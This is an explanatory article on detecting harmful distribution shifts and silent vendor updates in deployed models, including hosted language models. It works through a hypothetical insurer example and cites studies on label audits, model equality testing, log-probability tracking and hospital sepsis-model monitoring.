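A deployer that can afford a few fresh labels doesn't have to assume that the correct answers stay the same. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label most of the inputs and use a small number of human labels to correct its bias. In the simplest case,

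estimated error rate = (disagreement with the second model on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate on labelled inputs) − (disagreement with the second model on labelled inputs)

Suppose the insurer's model disagrees with a second language model on 14% of 1,500 unlabelled messages. Handlers check another 100 messages and find that the insurer's model got 9 wrong. It disagreed with the second model on 12 of the 100. The estimated error rate is 14 + 9 − 12 = 11%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is, because the second model's bias appears in both disagreement rates and cancels out. A good second model makes the estimate more precise.

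The monitor needs a labelled sample from a period when the model worked acceptably, and new labels for randomly chosen inputs at every step. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the second model or the kind of shift. It can also detect the effect of the new policy terms if the handlers apply those terms when they label. The experiments allowed a high chance of a false alarm, 25%.

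The combined method saved a modest number of labels. In one test, a small language model answered exam and common-sense questions, and the researchers added harder ones from step 200. Each step supplied 1 labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. When the method used GPT-4.1 as the second model and automatically chose how much to rely on it, it raised the alarm at about step 450.

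Both this monitor and the error estimator track the average error rate since monitoring began, so they react slowly when errors rise after a long good period. If the insurer's error rate is 6% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 12%, the average takes another 50 weeks to rise by 3 points. Restarting the monitor every few months would shorten the delay, but the guarantee would then apply to each period separately.

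### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

The insurer can also recreate a change in old messages whose correct answers it knows. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that use tables of customer data. It treats a change in the customers separately from a fault in the software that records them, because the two can look identical in the data.

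One example is a music service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a failed database join has replaced their listening counts with zeros. Those subscribers are as loyal as before, but the model's predictions about them become less accurate. A standard method estimates the model's performance by giving more weight to old records that resemble the current ones. It works well when behaviour has really changed, but for the failed join its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

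Suppose 10% of the insurer's labelled messages are dictated and 90% are typed. The model sorts 85% of the dictated ones and 95% of the typed ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 94%. Now 40% of messages are dictated, and a software update has started cutting off messages after 300 characters.

1. The insurer cuts its old labelled messages at 300 characters and sends them to the model again. Suppose accuracy on typed messages falls to 90%, while the short dictated ones are unaffected.
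2. It weights the results to match the current mix, which gives 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 90% = 88%.
3. It repeats the calculation with the full messages, which gives 91%.

Repairing the software would therefore recover 3 points. The estimate would have been 4.5 points with the old mix of messages, because a larger share of those messages were long.

This test needs one labelled sample and no new labels, and it works with a hosted model. But it gives an estimate, with no guarantee about false alarms. It also requires someone to identify the fault, and the relationship between messages and correct answers must stay the same within each group. The insurer cannot simulate messages about scooter fires by giving more weight to old messages, because none of the old ones describes such a fire.

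Leest and colleagues added artificial faults to real data and compared the estimates with the model's true performance. When some data were missing in the subscriber example, estimates that assumed no change were off by an average of 11.2 points in F1, a score that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Reproducing both the fault and the change in customers reduced the average error to 6.8 points.

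They also followed one model through twelve weeks in which labels arrived 37 days late. In one week, a failed join affected many records, but repairing it would have gained almost nothing. The method helped identify more valuable repairs, but it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled.

### A framework for hosted services

Kanneganti and colleagues designed their framework for clients of hosted models, so it looks like the best match for the insurer. It trains a surrogate, a small decision tree with at most four levels of questions, to imitate the hosted model's answers. It then changes one input feature at a time to measure how much each feature affects the surrogate, multiplies each feature's importance by its Fréchet distance from the baseline, and adds up the results. The framework classifies the shift as "real drift" if the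 total is above a threshold and as "pseudo drift" otherwise.

The framework classified 88% to 91% of windows correctly on five tabular datasets, including sensor readings, which was 13 to 22 percentage points better than the best rival on each dataset. A version that adjusts how often it checks reached 90% to 98%. The surrogate agreed with the hosted model on about 95% of inputs.

But the researchers counted a window as real drift if more than half of its data came from an altered stretch, whether or not the model did worse in it. Accuracy fell overall under the altered conditions, but the scores do not show that the framework can tell harmful windows from harmless ones. Around two thirds of the data were unaltered, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 62% to 68%. Altered examples also made up 40% of the surrogate's training data, and a client would not have such examples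 before the first shift.

The definitions have a deeper problem. Real drift is a change in the joint distribution P(X, Ŷ) of inputs and answers. Pseudo drift is a change in P(X) while P(Ŷ | X), the mapping from inputs to answers, stays roughly the same. But

P(X, Ŷ) = P(Ŷ | X) P(X)

so a change in P(X) alone also changes the joint distribution. In the hailstorm, the probability that a message is about hail and gets the answer "hail" rises from about 2% to about 10%, with no change in the model. By these definitions, every pseudo drift is also a real drift.

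If real drift required a change in the mapping, the overlap would disappear, but a frozen model's mapping stays fixed even when its accuracy falls. For example, garage messages might grow from 30% of the insurer's traffic to 50%. If the model still sorts 70% of them and 95% of the others correctly, its accuracy falls from 87.5% to 82.5%. This shift still meets the definition of pseudo drift, for which the researchers conclude that "the service can continue operating without corrective action".

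| Event | Inputs change | Mapping changes | Accuracy | Drift by the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailstorm, with hail sorted as well as other claims | Yes | No | Unchanged | Real and pseudo |
| More garage messages | Yes | No | Falls | Real and pseudo |
| New policy terms | No | No | Falls | Neither |
| Vendor update that corrects mistakes | No | Yes | Rises | Real |

The scoring method is more sensible than the definitions. Ignoring changes in features that don't affect the model's answers should prevent some needless alarms. However, the method suits tables with a few dozen columns, so the insurer would first have to turn its messages into features such as word counts. A high score would mean that a feature the model relies on has changed, but the insurer would still need labels to find out whether accuracy had fallen.

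### Checking a random sample

The plain alternative is to have someone label a random sample of current messages and count the model's mistakes. Suppose accuracy is normally 92%, and the insurer wants to detect a fall to 87%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of labels is

n = [(1.645 √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 √(0.87 × 0.13)) / (0.92 − 0.87)]² ≈ 213

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. A sample of 213 contains about 17 mistakes on average at 92% accuracy and about 28 at 87%. The insurer raises an alarm at 24 or more mistakes. Because mistakes come in whole numbers, the actual false alarm rate is closer to 6%.

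This calculation treats the 92% as known. If it is an estimate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 464 labels. Smaller falls take many more labels to detect. A fall from 92% to 90% takes about 1,220, even when the 92% is known.

If a handler needs a minute per message, one audit of 213 messages takes about three and a half hours. The table shows how much handler time different schedules require and the average delay in detecting a sudden fall to 87%. The delay accounts for the wait for the next audit and the chance that an audit misses the fall.

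| Schedule | Labels a year | Hours a year | Average delay | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 11,076 | 185 | 5 days | 3 |
| Monthly | 2,556 | 43 | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Quarterly | 852 | 14 | 10 weeks | 0.2 |

A fall of 5 points sends an extra 100 messages a week to the wrong team. About 325 messages are misrouted before the insurer notices if audits are monthly, and about 75 if they are weekly. Adding up results across audits would detect a small lasting fall sooner.

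Methods without fresh labels can be faster. D3M detected almost all of its test shifts with 200 inputs, which the insurer receives in less than a day. On the census data, the error estimator raised alarms an average of about 430 inputs after the shift, which is a day and a half of the insurer's traffic, but it missed half of the harmful shifts. Neither method would ever detect the new policy terms, but an audit detects the resulting loss of accuracy like any other, as long as the handlers know the new terms.

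A second model can reduce the number of messages the handler has to label for each audit. It labels the rest of the week's messages, and the insurer corrects for the second model's bias as Zhang and colleagues do. Their formulas imply that if the second model's disagreements with the first have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's real mistakes, about 165 human labels would give the same precision as 213. That would save the handler about 50 minutes per audit.

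The audit suits the insurer because a handler can usually tell the right category by reading the message. A bank that predicts loan defaults may wait months for the correct answer, however much it pays. A deployer in this position has more reason to accept the assumptions of a label-free method, but should still check the method's estimates when the answers arrive.

A random audit includes too few rare inputs to judge how the model handles them. A sample of 213 messages, for example, contains about two scooter fires. Once a reader or an input monitor has found the new kind of claim, a handler can check all 20 of that week's scooter fires in 20 minutes. The insurer should record these results separately, because adding hand-picked messages to the random sample would distort the estimate of overall accuracy.

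## When the vendor changes the model

Suppose the vendor replaces the insurer's model with a version trained on newer data. The insurer still receives the same kinds of messages, so the deployment distribution Q is unchanged, but the hidden training distribution has changed from P to P′. The new data may describe scooter batteries, which would narrow the gap between training and use. They may also contain less trade text, which would widen the gap for messages in garage shorthand. Neither change affects the messages, so a monitor that uses only the messages will not detect either one.

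A new version of a model can give very different answers to the same inputs. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 research papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the prompt or the surrounding software moved either version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points.

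The vendor can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to the vendor's standing instructions, safety filters and routing of requests between models, as well as quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits to save computing costs. P stays the same in these cases, but the insurer measured its 94% accuracy on the system as it was before the change.

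### Separating the two causes

The deployer can't tell from the model's answers to live messages whether the messages or the model changed. If the share of messages labelled hail rises from 2% to 10%, there may have been a hailstorm, or a new version of the model may have started labelling burst pipes as hail. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the inputs to a frozen model from an update that changes how well the model performs on given inputs.

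The insurer can separate the causes with two tests, each of which holds one side fixed:

- **Replay.** The insurer stores 500 old messages with agreed answers and sends them to the model every week, with the same instructions and settings. Since the messages never change, a lasting change in the answers must come from the vendor's side.
- **Input test.** The insurer embeds its live messages with a downloaded encoder and compares them with the reference sample. The hosted model plays no part in this, so an update can't set off the alarm.

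| Answers to replayed messages | Live messages | Example | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | An ordinary week | Continue its regular accuracy audits |
| Same | Different | The hailstorm | Read some of the new messages and check the model's accuracy on them |
| Different | Same | A vendor update | Score the replayed answers against the agreed ones |
| Different | Different | An update in the week of the storm | Do both |

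The audits in the first row are still necessary because new policy terms can make answers wrong without affecting either test.

When the model and the messages change at once, the insurer can still work out how much each change lowered accuracy. Suppose the old version sorted 94% of the stored messages correctly and the new one sorts 91%. Handlers then find that the new version sorts 89% of this week's messages correctly. The update lowered accuracy on the stored messages by 3 points, and the change in messages lowered the new version's accuracy by another 2. The insurer can't learn how the old version would have handled this week's messages unless the vendor still offers it.

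After an update, the insurer also has to remeasure the model's average confidence, its rate of "none of these" answers and its knowledge cutoff, because the existing baselines describe the old version. The stored messages and their embeddings remain valid.

### Answers that vary by themselves

Hosted models can answer identical requests differently even when nobody has changed anything. This happens even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness by making the model always pick the most likely token. The vendor's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch slightly affects the rounding in the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

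In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) measured this variation by repeatedly asking a model to rank the same ten items. Agreement between identical requests was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so nearly all the disagreement was unrelated to the passage of time. Someone who had compared only Monday's answers with Tuesday's might have blamed an update. A full ranking of ten items is unusually prone to vary, and the insurer's one-word categories should vary much less.

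The insurer can measure the normal variation in answers by replaying the 500 messages twice on the same day. Suppose about 10 answers (2%) differ. If the insurer sets the alarm at 20 changed answers, a weekly replay will give a false alarm about once every six years. An update that changes 6% of the answers will trigger the alarm about 98% of the time.

The noise level can also differ between versions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two successive versions of Claude Sonnet as judges of other models' answers. On one benchmark, about 5.2% of the first version's verdicts flipped between runs, compared with 3.6% of the second's. The insurer should therefore set the alarm level again after each update.

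### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects several answers to each prompt and runs a two-sample test on them, since a single answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving another. In the main experiments, models continued 25 Wikipedia passages, with up to 50 tokens per answer and an average of ten answers per prompt.

The test applies maximum mean discrepancy to the answers themselves rather than to embeddings. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which their tokens match. If each word is one token, "the customer reports a stolen car" and "the customer reports a missing car" match in five of six positions.

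At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five open models. Some versions were quantised, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. An update meant to improve programming could therefore also change how a model sorts claims.

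In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each one model served by one company. All of them served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. The insurer has no published weights to compare with, so it would use answers it collected earlier from the same service to detect changes since then.

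The test's power varies a lot. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found power below 0.2, and usually close to 0.05, against quantised copies of smaller models. It also found that two instances of the same model could differ quite a lot.

Cost matters less to the insurer than to researchers who monitor hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly tests of one model would cost $146 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At the same price per test, weekly tests would cost less than a dollar a year.

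### Log-probability tracking

If the service returns token probabilities, a single token of output is enough to detect very small changes. In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. They do this ten times at each of two dates and average the results for each token. If āᵢ is the earlier average for token i, b̄ᵢ the later one and k the number of tokens, the test statistic is

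S = (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + … + |āₖ − b̄ₖ|) / k

Suppose the averages for three tokens changed from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.56, −1.11 and −3.15. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so their mean, S, is 0.10. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

The letter "x" is unrelated to insurance, but fine-tuning and quantisation typically affect all of a model's parameters, so they usually shift these probabilities too. The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for comparing scores on 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

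The limitation is access, since only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

### Inputs on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves similar sensitivity with text output alone. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses border inputs, for which two tokens tie as the most likely start of the answer.

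To see why these inputs are so sensitive, suppose only two tokens matter. The model gives each a score, and the first token's score is higher by g. At temperature T, the model picks the first token with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

A small update raises g by 0.01. The table shows how p changes when the tokens were tied and when the first token was already well ahead.

| Temperature | Tied (g from 0 to 0.01) | Well ahead (g from 2 to 2.01) |
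|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 88.1% to 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | Almost 100% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | Almost 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | Almost 100% both times |

At a very low temperature, the update makes one token nearly certain if the top tokens were tied, but has no visible effect if one token was already the clear favourite. The paper proves this for any number of tokens. For two tokens, its formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio reduces to p(1 − p)δ²/T², where δ is the change in g. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches 0. With a clear favourite, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to 0.

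Exact ties are common, though they should be practically impossible. The researchers attribute them to limited numerical precision and to the same variation in outputs across identical requests that complicates replay.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every check. If the model hasn't changed and every input still splits evenly between two answers, the chance that each of the five gives the same answer all three times is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. After an update, the answers are usually no longer tied, so each input gives the same answer every time.

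On altered copies of nine small open models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only text cost $67, about thirty times as much, and reached 0.88. But being a border input for one model barely raises an input's chance of being one for another, so the insurer would have to find new border inputs after a major update.

The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. To monitor for changes, they used only an earlier selection of endpoints, 53 of which had border inputs.

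### How often the models changed

B3IT detected eight lasting changes on those 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted only large jumps, so they probably missed smaller changes. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none occurred on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. When they asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

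Some studies instead measured whether a model's behaviour on a task had changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth, still available under its old name, continued to favour founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller.

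*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looked at the length of answers from models that were supposed to be frozen. Answers from one GPT-4 version became about 4% shorter each month, while those from two older versions stayed the same length. This is weaker evidence than a replay because the prompts were not a fixed set. The analysis adjusted for prompt length and whether the prompts were in English, but people may have started asking about different things.

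*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) tested a dated version of GPT-5.4 on the same 164 programming tasks in spring and again in August, and found no strong evidence of a change.

### What a pinned version fixes

The usual advice is to pin a version, which means requesting the model by a name that the vendor promises not to reassign. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" over "gpt-4o", an alias that may later point to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall report that the alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months.

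Pinning is worthwhile because it prevents the largest changes and lets the insurer test a new version before switching. But the vendor eventually retires the old version. Facchini found that vendors promised between zero and six months' notice, usually in documentation they can edit, so a deployer that needs longer notice has to negotiate that in its contract.

Even a pinned model name may not fix everything that affects the answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude version whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. One component of the measured bias still halved during the study while another stayed exactly the same, a change that a single overall score could have hidden. The model's pattern of reasoning before it answered also changed.

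Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, ask whether a model's name still refers to the configuration that somebody evaluated. If it doesn't, a claim about the model may have been true, but nobody can tell which system it was true of. They examined the code OpenAI returned with each answer, which identifies the configuration that produced it. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt 69,600 times, divided equally among six model names. Each name, including those for dated versions, returned between 37 and 223 different codes.

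These numbers don't show that the models' behaviour changed that often. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code represents, and Zhu and Zhang found that it did not predict how consistent a model's answers were. The insurer would learn more by monitoring the answers. It can't directly verify which model the vendor is serving, since none of the nine vendors Abraham and Bucknall examined lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

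### Different answers are not always worse

These methods detect any systematic difference but don't identify its cause, and many alarms probably come from harmless changes in hardware or software. In one case that log-probability tracking flagged, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them had changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on programming tasks.

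But faults in the serving software can also do harm. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. After an alarm, the insurer should therefore test the model on its own task before complaining to the vendor or switching models. Handlers don't need to label anything for this test after a model change, because the insurer already has the right answers to its 500 stored messages.

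Suppose 30 of the 500 answers changed. If the new version corrected 12 old mistakes, made 12 new ones and replaced six wrong answers with other wrong answers, accuracy is unchanged. If it made 20 new mistakes and corrected only five, accuracy has fallen by 3 points. An update that was equally likely to correct a mistake as to make one would give a split at least that bad only about one time in 500. Two separate samples of 500 messages with the same accuracies, 94% and 91%, would give much weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.04.

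The overall score can still hide a problem in one category. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal failures that overall measures miss. If the 500 stored messages follow the insurer's usual mix, only about ten of them concern hail, so the insurer should store extra messages about hail and score them separately.

A cheap probe can also miss a change that matters. A new safety filter might affect only messages that mention explosions, without changing the answers to "x" or the border inputs. So the insurer should keep replaying real messages every week, even when the probes raise no alarm. It should also add new kinds of claim, such as scooter fires, to the stored set once its handlers have agreed on the right answers.

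## What monitoring in practice has caught and missed

Hospitals offer the best record of how monitoring a vendor's model works in practice. They have long used prediction models that vendors trained on other hospitals' patients. They also eventually learn which patients fell ill, so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review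 and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic put the model's AUROC for telling patients with sepsis from the rest between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's health system tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Flagging the same share at random would have missed 82%. The model caught only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

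Comparing Michigan's patients with earlier ones there could not have revealed this, just as the insurer's baseline could not reveal its problem with garage messages. A comparison with Epic's 405,000 encounters might have shown that the patients differed, but not that the model was less accurate. A labelled audit would have revealed the problem quickly. About 700 stays, 50 of them with sepsis, are enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.63 from one of 0.76 more than 90% of the time, according to the standard formula for AUROC sampling error. Michigan Medicine had that many stays in about six days.

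The audit would still have depended on how the hospital defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. A hospital that used billing codes in its audit might have got a better result. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more cases, and the AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

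Results varied widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In one network of nine hospitals, AUROCs were lowest at the two where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about the next, even in the same network. But vendors' figures are not always too high. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration had an average AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

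### Alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the sepsis model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
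| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone, but this explains only part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14.4% by the third week. It also would have left the number of alerts unchanged, but that number rose by 43%.

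A comparison with the hospitals' own baseline would have caught the change early. The share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the nine weeks ending with the first case, and was already outside that range one week later. The number of alerts was still ordinary that week because there were fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses reported too many of them. A single hospital's figures vary more than the total for 24, so a monitor at one hospital might have taken longer to detect the change. An input monitor would presumably have detected it too, since the mix of patients had changed so much.

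The hospitals could not have learned from either monitor whether the alerts were wrong, which only a labelled audit could have settled. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified because the remaining patients were sicker. A hospital could not safely guess, because the performance of Epic's deterioration model on COVID-19 patients varied between studies. In the studies that Patel and colleagues collected, its AUROC at Michigan was 0.80 both for 607 patients with COVID-19 and for 21,740 without it, but it was 0.63 in another study of 500 COVID-19 patients.

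### A version that hospitals train themselves

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version running unseen on the same patients. The old version's use of antibiotics as a predictor was a suspected weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions may have reflected what the doctor knew.

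Fine-tuning also gives the hospital some of the training data that a deployer usually lacks. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. The hospital could compare new patients with those encounters. When the researchers tested the model on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, they found no drift in its weekly performance.

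Hospitals still needed different alert thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, with a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. At those thresholds, at least 74% of flagged patients at each of the four health systems did not have sepsis.

One weakness of the new version is easier to find by checking inputs than by measuring accuracy. Its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Epic recommends disregarding them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only 42% of the total. An audit with the same exclusion would miss the problem, but the hospital could find it by counting how many patients lack a blood count.

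Alerts can also distort the labels an audit relies on. The 2026 validation counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. The model then appears more accurate partly because it influenced the doctors. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during its test. The insurer can do the same by hiding the model's category from handlers until they have chosen their own.

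Even with hidden scores, measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues tested the same predictions against three accepted definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition between two audits could therefore see a large change in AUROC even if its patients and model stayed the same. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure included many people who went home, most of whom were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk.

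### Drift detectors on X-rays

The pandemic also gave researchers a real shift for testing drift detectors. In the Ontario hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, an input test detected the shift caused by COVID-19, while the X-ray model's average AUROC barely moved. The steady AUROC is limited reassurance, because it covers a fixed list of 14 findings and would not reflect a failure to recognise a disease that is not on the list. The insurer would have the same problem if it measured accuracy on its six categories and counted every scooter fire as "fire".

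The test compared two sets of X-rays using maximum mean discrepancy. It represented each image by the classifier's outputs and by a compressed version from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images from a short list of numbers. To find how many X-rays the test needs, the researchers simulated changes in the patient mix. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients. With 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

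The test also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 to trigger an alarm. The researchers could not explain this difference in sensitivity. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector that catches one kind of change will catch another of the same size.

Badea and colleagues altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, to test which signals indicate harm to a classifier's performance. Across two classifiers, a monitor of the models' internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. The average movement in the output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score, the mean squared error of those probabilities, would worsen. Signals from the internal numbers predicted this no better than always guessing the average harm, although one of them was best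 at predicting losses in AUROC. A deployer who receives output probabilities can therefore track the better predictor of a worsening Brier score.

A model can also keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which this happened over nine years. An audit that measured only AUROC would have missed the decline. To detect it, the hospital would have had to compare predicted risks with the share of patients who developed the condition.

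Guan and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be ordinary variation, but an input monitor would have missed all of it because the inputs had not changed.

### Who checks after launch

Wong and colleagues write in their 2026 validation that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without checking them internally, citing a 2025 study by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues on how US hospitals use and evaluate predictive models. Outside evidence may also be missing. Guan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 64 of 100 commercial AI products for radiology had no peer-reviewed evidence. A hospital's own audit may be the only independent test of such a product.

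DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the period before launch. The trade publication reports that almost every health system now has a process for validating a tool before clinicians use it, but raises concerns about who checks for drift eighteen months later. It also warns that AI features that appear inside existing business software don't go through the same committee. A trade article is weaker evidence than a survey, but both accounts indicate that a hospital can't take continued checking for granted.

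Hospital leaders and doctors' organisations have begun to discuss what vendors should do after launch. In October 2026, Dyrda discussed vendor accountability with two chief medical information officers, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians (*‘AI is a living organism’*, 2026). The following month, the American Medical Association published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, AI developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). Cooperation matters for monitoring because the hospital has the outcomes, while the vendor has the original training data and knows what it has changed in the model.

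### Monitoring in other industries

Organisations outside medicine have many monitoring tools but little published evidence that they work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and most of the rest websites for monitoring tools. The most common techniques included alert thresholds, automatic alerts and dashboards. The sources mainly detected problems with fixed limits on a metric, rules, measures of distance between distributions, and language models that judge other models' outputs. Fewer compared embeddings, and only two monitored concept drift, the kind of change that the insurer's new policy terms would cause.

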